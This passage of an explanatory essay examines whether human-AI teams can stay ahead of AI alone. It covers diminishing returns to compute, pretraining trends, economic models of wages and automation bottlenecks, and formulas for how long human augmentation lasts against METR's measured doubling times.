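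But the size of a "step" in this argument depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Each extra unit of capability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long. Ten times the compute adds only 0.39 units, which looks modest but corresponds to tasks about four times as long. Measured by task length, the returns still diminish, but much more gently. A company may find ten times the compute worth buying if its AI can then work alone for a month instead of a week.

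We can't use either scale to predict what happens close to the physical limits. Sixteen steps would turn a task of a few hours into one longer than the age of the universe, which is a meaningless result. The relationship comes from models released up to 2025 and may stop holding well before that point.

For the contest between people and machines, though, the important question is whether returns fall sharply just above the human level, and it is hard to see why they would. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food our ancestors could find, and neither constraint has much to do with the limits of intelligence. Differences among people also suggest there is room above the average, since some people produce vastly better mathematics than others even though human brains are built to much the same plan. Diminishing returns strongly suggest that further progress will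 take more resources, but they give little reason to think it will stop near the human level.

Machines could also make up for limited individual ability with numbers. Even if no AI could ever be better than an excellent human scientist, a company could still run a million AIs at that level. Many would duplicate each other's work, and all would have to wait for slow experiments, but one augmented person would be competing with all of them.

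### What would happen if the supplies ran short?

Logarithmic returns allow steady progress as long as the inputs keep multiplying. If algorithms stayed the same, matching the improvement of 0.55 a year would require multiplying training compute by about 26 every year. No industry can keep that up for long, but companies haven't had to because their algorithms have also improved.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They compared models trained with the same recipe at different sizes to measure how much compute alone improved capability, then credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Only three families of Llama models had enough data for the first step, and the estimates ranged from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

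Their central estimate implies that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 a year, compared with 0.55 when both were improving. Progress would fall to roughly half its earlier speed, though given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could fall to a fifth or hardly change. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

The slowdown might be worse than this for two reasons. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage would also slow the discovery of better ones. And some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If companies couldn't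 do larger training runs, they would miss some of these gains. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Evidence from 2026 points to an even larger role for algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Both still consider compute essential. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform*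 (2026) points out that "most" models may not include the largest ones.

Kaplan's figure also changes Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve. Forethought had expected the next generation of models to need 10²⁹ operations. If models that took 10²⁶ are about as capable as the ones it expected, developers have already achieved three of the twelve tenfold improvements in its estimate, leaving nine. The ceiling would then be closer than in 2025, but still very far away.

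### Has pretraining reached its limit?

Many people expected a stall in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and for a while the evidence seemed to support them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports measurements of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

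Then pretraining started improving again, as measured by log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers show the model the first three words and record the probability it gives to "chocolate". They do this for each word, or piece of a word, in a test set, then average the negative logarithms of the probabilities. A lower average means the model predicts the text better.

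Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Kaplan also published a falling loss curve for Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it includes three unreleased models, and the latest is well ahead of the company's best public model.

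OpenAI's data should be read with caution because the test set is small and comes from the company's own code, so some of the improvement could reflect more code in the training data rather than better general learning. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this. Raschka wants to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from bigger training runs, which might run into supply limits, and how much came from better methods.

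Still, this is the opposite of what a stall would look like. It also matches broader measures. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

Electricity will probably limit AI before physics does. Forethought estimates that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow about 100-fold before reaching 10% to 30%. With the same chips and algorithms, 100 times the training compute would yield only about 1.4 steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient, which would add another 1.6 steps. After that, the industry would have to rely on better algorithms, a new kind of chip or a larger energy supply, which takes years to build. Growth in compute therefore has to slow at some point. The evidence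 so far doesn't show that progress in capabilities has started to slow, or when it will.

### Which reading of the forecast survives?

On the solved-task reading, hybrids lose their lead because everyone reaches the best possible result. This will happen in some fields, because hard problems, chaos and missing information do limit performance. A hospital that sorts patients by symptoms alone may reach its limit quickly. But reaching the limit in one field is no evidence that another field is near its own, and a person who ties with a machine at the limit has kept up only in the sense that neither can improve.

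The stall reading holds only if the ceiling lies above the level where machines become useful partners and below the crossover point, where a person no longer adds anything. In the earlier example, the person's crossover point was a machine accuracy of about 89%. Suppose the machine starts at 80%, halves its error rate every year, and can't improve beyond 99.5%. The hybrid would lose its lead after about ten months, long before the machine reached its ceiling at a little more than five years.

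Raising the ceiling to 99.99% would let the machine improve for another five and a half years, but the hybrid would lose its lead in the same month as before. The ceiling would preserve the hybrid's lead only if it were below 89%, and any higher ceiling would leave the month unchanged.

The ceiling doesn't have to be much higher than human ability for AI to do better alone. In the Bayesian model of people who count overlapping evidence twice, this can happen even when the AI's information is less than twice as precise as the person's. To prevent this, diminishing returns would have to become almost prohibitive within that narrow range. Physical limits are several orders of magnitude above the brain, and supply limits seem more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

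Even where machines face a low ceiling, the hybrid may not keep its advantage. If missing information keeps a machine at 70%, a person with the same information can't fix its remaining errors, so *r* is close to zero and any mistaken correction makes the pair worse. The person helps only if they know something the machine doesn't, like the forecaster who knows where fog collects. That knowledge keeps the hybrid ahead until someone gives it to the machine.

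So the overtaking reading fits the evidence best for most work in which machines are still improving. The main exception is a deliberate stall. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Pachocki proposes the limits for safety and doesn't present them as a way to preserve a role for people. But a limit that held would have that effect in any field where machines had not yet passed the crossover point, though it would come about ten years too late for chess.

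## Do people stay useful after AI alone is better?

Once an AI working alone beats every hybrid at a task, the hybrid period for that task is over, but people may keep doing the work for years. Calling them "competitive" can mean that they improve the result, that they are worth what they are paid, or that they can still earn an income and influence decisions. A lawyer who makes an AI's contracts 1% better may not be worth a fee that doubles the price of the contracts. A clerk who is slower than an AI may keep a job because the AI is more valuable doing other work. A landlord can collect rent without being better than a machine at any task. The experiments and chess tournaments measured only whether people improve the result.

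### What the next dollar buys

The $1,000 budget test from the discussion of Kulveit and Hadshar's post is a way to judge whether a person is worth the money. The hybrid period lasts as long as the best split of the budget includes both people and AI.

Suppose the project is to find errors in a piece of software. The figures are illustrative.

| Spent on AI | Spent on people | Errors found now | Errors found after AI improves |
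|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 80 | 98 |
| $900 | $100 | 86 | 97 |
| $500 | $500 | 70 | 85 |

At first, the best split of the budget gives $100 to a human reviewer. After the AI improves, the reviewer may still catch an error the AI missed, but spending that $100 on more AI would catch more errors. The test allows for tenfold price changes, so it excludes cases where people stay in the best split only because AI is briefly expensive.

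Companies already keep the accounts that such a test needs, so researchers could track how much of the cost of trading, programming or advertising goes to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, compares the company's internal use of AI agents with the cost of human labour. But companies' spending may reflect habit or legal requirements as well as results. It is also hard to say where a project begins. Even if AI does all the work, somebody has to explain what they want, and the test doesn't specify whether that counts as part of the project.

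A company that uses a person and a machine together also has to pay for both. *The human-machine paradox* (Zanardelli, 2025) simulates a company that can give each task to a person, a machine or both. After costs, its simulated company keeps 40% to 60% of the value of a person's output and 70% to 90% of a machine's. If it keeps 50% for a person and 80% for a machine, it keeps only 30% for the pair, because it pays both sets of costs. The pair's work must then be far better than the machine's to be worth more after costs.

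On hard tasks, pairs that gained a lot from working together had a net value of up to 0.22, compared with 0.08 for people and 0.03 for machines. Pairs that gained nothing often came last and sometimes lost money. If mistakes were very expensive, a pair could still be the best choice even when machines were better than people at every level of difficulty. But Zanardelli chose the size of the gains from working together, so the simulation can't show how often real pairs would achieve them.

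### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A person may also be worth paying because AI can't yet do some part of the job. In the simplest model of such a bottleneck, output is the smaller of two quantities:

Y = min(A, B)

A is the work that AI can do, and B is the work it can't. Suppose a software company's AI can write 100 new features a week, but the staff can work out what customers want, and get everyone to agree to it, for only five of them. The company then releases five features a week. A better AI wouldn't raise that number, but another good manager might raise it to six. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

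Amdahl's law is less extreme, because it lets people spend the time they save on the work that only they can do. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967 to describe how much extra processors can speed up a program. If people must do a share *h* of the original work, and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project used to need 100 hours of work, and people must still do 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 hours' work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours and the whole project takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 human hours, so the project can never get more than 10 times faster.

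People draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the human part becomes very valuable. In the original project, a tool that let people do their 10 hours of work in five would have cut the total from 100 hours to 95. With AI doing the rest, the same tool cuts it from 10.9 hours to 5.9, which nearly doubles output. This may be the best economic argument for augmentation, since improving people matters most when they are the slowest part.

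The other conclusion is that rivals will automate the work humans still do. If a company's AI could also do the last 10 hours of work 100 times faster, the company would finish the whole job in one hour, about 11 times as fast as its competitor. Many customers would accept slightly worse work at that speed. If the company could automate only five of those 10 hours, the other five would become the new bottleneck, and it would have an even stronger reason to automate them.

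*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) supports the first conclusion as long as automation is partial. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can focus on the rest, which become more valuable because the finished product depends on every task, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb add that forecasts based on how many of a job's tasks AI can do will exaggerate how many workers it displaces.

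But companies may automate a task even when people do it better, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper divides a data scientist's job into five steps: choosing a question, finding data, analysing the data, drafting a report and presenting it. In its model, AI can pass work directly from one step to the next, but a person has to check the output at the end of each run of AI steps. Giving a person a step in the middle of a run splits the run in two, which adds a check.

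Suppose each check takes 10 minutes, and a person needs 20 minutes for the analysis. If AI finds the data and drafts the report but a person does the analysis, the person must check the data, analyze it and check the draft, which takes at least 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the person checks only the report. Even if the report is wrong half the time and the AI has to start again, the checks take 20 minutes on average.

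Demirer and colleagues found a matching pattern in data on how people use AI. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the steps before or after. This doesn't prove the theory, because neighbouring steps may also be alike in other ways that suit AI. If the theory is right, people could lose work suddenly. Small improvements in AI would change little until it became reliable enough to run several steps in a row, and then a company might hand all of them to AI at once.

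### Comparative advantage and the working horse

Even if AI were better at everything, people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Under this principle, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, two parties gain from trade when each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 sales calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one call. The AI gives up 10 reports for each call it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore make calls, even though the AI is ten times as fast at them.

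The principle doesn't determine how much the person will earn. An employer could get the same call from six minutes of AI time, so the person's hour is worth no more than that. The person can earn at most $50 an hour if AI costs $500 an hour, and at most 10 cents if it costs $1. The person has a comparative advantage in both cases. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that the principle is consistent with a wage too low to buy food.

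Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million in 1960. Most were no longer worth keeping, even though they were no weaker than before and probably kept a comparative advantage over tractors at some jobs.

Farmers may have replaced horses with tractors more because of the costs of shelter, vets and their own time than because of the cost of feed. A common explanation is that a horse's work came to be worth less than its feed, but tractors should have made feed cheaper, because they helped farmers grow more of it and left fewer horses to eat it. Tractors did much less to reduce the other costs of keeping a horse.

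The horse's surroundings also changed. Towns rebuilt their roads for cars and no longer had places to tie up a horse, so a horse became less useful for a trip to the shops. People could face a similar problem. If someone's job is mainly talking to colleagues, and AI systems replace 99% of those colleagues, that person may get less done even though they are as capable as before.

Unlike horses, though, people can use better tools. Their wages could still fall if those tools improve too slowly. In a simple model, companies can buy equipment for people to use or machines that work alone, and they invest wherever the return is higher. Suppose workers receive two-thirds of the income from the work they do with equipment, a traditional assumption in economics. Wages then fall unless the productivity of human work with equipment grows at least a third as fast as that of the machines that work alone.

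If those machines improve by 10% a year, human work has to improve by about 3.3% a year to keep wages from falling. If human work improves by only 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year, because companies spend less and less on equipment for people. In this model, augmentation can protect wages while improving more slowly than AI, but it has to keep improving.

### What economic models predict about wages

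AI researchers and executives tend to expect much faster growth than economists. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the difference to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious limits. Much also depends on whether AI can eventually do every task the economy needs.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will be able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power will keep growing without limit. It separates bottleneck work, such as growing food and producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. In the model, AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where their pay is too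 low to make automation worthwhile.

As with the person making sales calls, a worker can then earn no more than the value of the computing power that would replace them. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that could eventually exist. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

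Pay may rise steeply before AI can do every task. While AI can do everything except one essential task, the people who can do it are scarce and earn more. When AI learns that task too, the extra pay disappears. Restrepo expects a gradual change if computing power is the main shortage, and sudden drops in pay if computers are plentiful and each new algorithm can be used immediately.

Average wages in the model end up higher than before AI because people could always set up a zone without AI and work for one another as they used to, so as a group they never have to accept less. But this argument fails if the zone needs something that AI also uses, such as land. Restrepo acknowledges this, and it is central to Epoch AI's pessimism about the long run. If data centres can outbid farms for land, food might cost more than a person can earn. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of a one in three chance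 that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, but this wouldn't help someone who owns no land.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) also considers an economy where people always keep some essential tasks. The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, as in the model where output is the smaller of A and B. When it is one or higher, no task is essential.

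With their preferred value of 0.3, AI that did a third of the economy's work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.5, output would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so it doesn't count what people freed from the automated work could do elsewhere.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the coming decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a steady growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, income becomes infinite before 2060 (a sign that the model has stopped being realistic), unless some essential tasks always require people.

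If people keep those tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to workers, the opposite of Restrepo's result. The economy can grow only as fast as people get better at their remaining work, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Augmentation would then help everyone by raising the whole economy's growth rate.

They suggest that people will probably do some tasks for several more decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. These tasks are hard for today's machines, but nobody has shown that they always will be. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a middle case in which AI does all mental work but can never do one essential physical task. Under its assumptions, if physical work accounts for 30% of the value of production, workers keep 30% of all income no matter how rich the economy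 becomes.

Keeping a bottleneck may be hard because doing the work helps AI learn it. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), production creates data that improve AI. When tasks depend strongly on one another, the economy needs more of what people still do, which may help wages at first. But that work also produces the data that AI lacked, so wages eventually stop growing. The paper describes this as labour training its own replacement. The last stage of automation is slow because people's share of tasks shrinks according to a power law. Under the simplest such law, a share that halves between year 10 and year 20 doesn't halve again until year 40.

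*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* presents an earlier model in which timing also matters a lot. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough for investment to keep creating work for people, but they collapse if AI takes over every task.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If the economy grows fivefold while their share falls from 60% to 30%, their total pay is still 2.5 times what it was. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. But their historical data come from a period when machines left a lot of work to people, so the data are weak evidence about an economy in which AI can do everything.

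Averages can also hide large losses. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace move to other tasks and earn less than before, while the pay of those who help build AI and work alongside it grows faster than the economy. The ratio of the two groups' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining would therefore help the people who moved into the better-paid group without narrowing the gap for everyone else.

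### Jobs reserved for people

People may keep some jobs even if AI would do them better and more cheaply. The law reserves some of these for people, such as serving on a jury or sitting in a parliament. Others depend on trust. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists trust and empathy among the reasons a person may remain central to a job while AI assists. In other cases, customers prefer a person. Chess fans still follow grandmasters, although an engine on a phone plays better, and much of a tournament's audience would leave if engines replaced the grandmasters.

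Jobs like these show that people are in demand, not that they do the work better than AI. One way to tell the two apart is to hide who did the work. If listeners prefer a person's song to an AI's without knowing who made either, the person's song is better in quality, but if the preference appears only after they find out, they value the person behind the music. The Indian framework also includes companies that abandon automation because its quality is too low, but in those cases AI alone wasn't yet better.

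Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" will protect as many jobs as people expect. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never got tired and was available at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it. In his model, AI can make up for the lack of a human touch with more computing power. That is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or a friend's wedding speech, where the person is part of what people want.

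Laws that require a human in a job can preserve the job without preserving much influence. A judge who approves every AI recommendation keeps the title and salary but decides nothing. Overruling the AI often would give the judge real influence, but if the AI is better, it may also make the decisions worse. The law can also change, especially if a country that drops the requirement gets faster or cheaper results.

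People can have an income without a job. Epoch AI's article mentions dividends, government welfare and charity, and stresses that people could live well even if wages fell below subsistence. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Horses had no such options because they couldn't own land or vote. But workers would lose the influence they now have through strikes. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working today, whereas in the economy he models they "would not be missed". Strikes would achieve very little there, and people would have to rely on their votes and property instead.

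## How long can augmentation keep pace?

A one-time improvement in people's abilities buys a limited amount of time against machines that keep improving. Suppose a person and an AI are equally capable today on some measure, and the AI's capability doubles every T months. If an implant or a drug makes the person k times as capable overnight, the AI draws level after t months, when 2^(t/T) = k. That gives

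t = T × log₂(k)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the AI needs. With T = 6 and k = 4, the AI needs two, so the boost lasts a year.

| AI capability doubles every | 2-fold boost lasts | 4-fold boost lasts | 1,000-fold boost lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7 months | 3 years |

The formula puts numbers on the objection by niplav that a machine can cancel an implant's fixed gain by improving.

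A boost that arrives late does even less. At T = 6, AI becomes four times as capable every year, so a fourfold boost that arrives next year only restores today's balance. Embryo selection takes about 20 years to produce an adult. If AI could keep up that rate for that long, its capability would double 40 times, or increase about a trillionfold.

Lasting parity therefore requires augmentation that keeps improving. If people's abilities double every H months after the first boost, the AI catches up after log₂(k) ÷ (1/T − 1/H) months. With T = 6 and k = 4, the AI would catch up after 16 months instead of a year if people's abilities doubled every two years, and after seven years if they doubled every seven months. The AI would never catch up if people's abilities doubled at least as often as its own. No method of changing the brain has come close to that rate.

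A commenter on niplav's post suggests wiring brains together, which would let the boost grow as more people joined. Even if a network of n brains were n times as capable as one person, which is a very generous assumption, the growth would end once all eight billion people were linked. That would be worth about 33 doublings, or 16 years at T = 6.

### What does "twice as capable" mean?

The formula needs a measure on which doubling makes sense, and most measures of intelligence don't provide one. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, so the seven points that embryo selection might add can't be turned into a value of k. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks into one scale, has the same problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The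 record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. But nobody can say what score would represent twice the capability of a model that scores 174.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the AI usually finishes much sooner.

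Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

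For questions with right and wrong answers, the override condition gives a better unit, the machine's odds of being right. A machine that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and one that is right 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1. The person stops helping when the machine's odds reach *r*/*w*, the rate at which the person fixes wrong answers divided by the rate at which they spoil right ones. If the machine's odds double every T months, multiplying *r*/*w* by k postpones the crossover by T × log₂(k) months. The person in the earlier example had a ratio of 8. Augmentation that raised it to 32 would move the crossover from an accuracy of 89% to 97%, a delay of two doublings. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because the machine's remaining errors may get harder to catch.

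The formula also treats the person and the AI as rivals, while the forecast concerns hybrids, which improve as the AI does. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic staff report doing about 12 times as much work with the company's internal models. No implant offers a comparable gain. But this gain is human uplift, which can keep growing after the person no longer adds anything to what the AI would do alone. Augmentation has to maintain the person's contribution, and better AI tools don't necessarily help with that.

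### Putting in current rates

In January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over its whole record, which starts in 2019, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

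On these figures, a fourfold boost would last 13 months at the long-run rate, just under 9 months at the rate since 2023 and about 7 months at the latest rate.

The horizons themselves are uncertain, but the formula uses only their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Under some assumptions the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

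Company data show uneven progress. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents, working unaided, had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

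The overall odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. The table shows how long each kind of work would take at that rate to reach odds of 8 to 1, the crossover for the person in the example.

| Work | Success in October 2026 | Odds | Months until 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 3.8 | 5 |
| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 0.85 | 15 |
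| Writing inference code | 25% | 0.33 | 21 |

These dates are only illustrative, because they rest on two measurements, the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October, and people differ in how well they catch errors. But the 16-month gap between the top and bottom rows still matters, because both kinds of work happen within one company. Quadrupling *r*/*w* would add about nine months to every row, which is less than that gap.

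### Do benchmarks exaggerate the pace?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's chart overstates the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. Naam compared forecasts based on the chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the best models of September 2026, the chart implied that AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam estimates that this was 133 times the length observed at OpenAI and 177 times the length observed at Google, which implies actual lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models instead of the best ones, the ratios were 33 and 41.

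His explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR makes a similar point about its own measurements. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and AI does noticeably worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test marks it.

If Naam is right only about the level, the forecast changes only modestly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the latest rate the hybrid period would end 18 months later than the chart suggests. A fourfold boost would still last only seven months. A slower rate would matter much more. Naam finds that the reliable task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the doubling time T is longer in real work, and every improvement to people lasts proportionally longer. But four months at one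 company is a short record, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which might be ahead.

AI lags most clearly in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a choice of research direction, so hybrids should keep pace for longer in this kind of work. But the models are improving here too. METR rated the newer ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects the rate of improvement to remain hard to measure.

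### When AI speeds up AI research

T is constant in the formula, but AI now does part of the research that determines it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before that, measured by the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

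Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how much work researchers get done:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up discovery 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
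3. The easiest discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so by now the figure may need to be about 10.

That is close to the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, but people can misjudge such gains badly, as the developers in Becker's trial did.

If the acceleration continues, even an enormous boost won't last long. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the last. A fourfold boost would last 10.8 months instead of 12, and a thousandfold boost would last 27 months instead of 60. No boost could last longer than 30 months, the sum of all future doubling times. Real progress can't accelerate forever, and Cotra's third step is a reason it might not accelerate for long, since AI has to provide more and more help just to hold the faster pace. But even assuming a constant T may overstate how long people can keep up.

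By the same reasoning, enhanced people who worked on AI would shorten T themselves, which is a problem for augmentation. Under Cotra's assumption about labour and computing power, making every AI researcher four times as productive would double the rate at which algorithms improve.

### How long have machines taken to pass people?

Chess programs took 30 years to go from ordinary play to beating the best human player. In 1967, Mac Hack played in human tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Go programs improved faster. They reached the level of good amateurs in about 2008, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

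Regan's chess ratings also suggest that a human partner was worth several years of engine progress, though the uncertainty in the ratings is large. In 2007–08, hybrids rated 121 points above engines alone. By 2013, engines had gained 98 points. At that rate, they would need nearly seven years to make up the hybrids' lead. Excluding moves after the 60th shrinks both the lead and the gain, and raises the estimate to between seven and eight years.

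A similar contribution would be worth much less time in a field where machines improve faster. In ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's software tasks, the 2.3-fold shift in time horizons came from an error as large as the typical difference between two people. If that means a fast expert is 2.3 times as fast as a typical one, AI would close that gap in about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months. The people in METR's data were all skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, so the gap between a beginner and the best programmer alive is much larger.

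The hybrid period also doesn't necessarily end when AI passes the best person. Hybrids still had a clear lead over chess engines ten years after Kasparov's defeat. In go, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games in 2023 by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. A person who knew about that weakness could have improved the program's play, at least until its developers fixed the flaw.

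### Forecasts from two decades to two years

According to a comment on niplav's post, Kurzweil forecast in a 2001 reply to the physicist Stephen Hawking that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for a couple of extra decades. A one-time boost couldn't last that long at anything like current rates of AI progress. Even if AI's capability doubled only once a year, keeping up for 20 years would take a boost of about a millionfold. But Kurzweil had in mind electronics that would keep improving inside the augmented mind, so the limit in his argument is that the biological brain would do a shrinking share of the work. His two decades would start when the enhancement became available, so the forecast hasn't been tested yet. It does require enhancement to arrive before AI overtakes people, which now looks less likely because AI has advanced a long way while implants still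 mainly help people with paralysis use computers.

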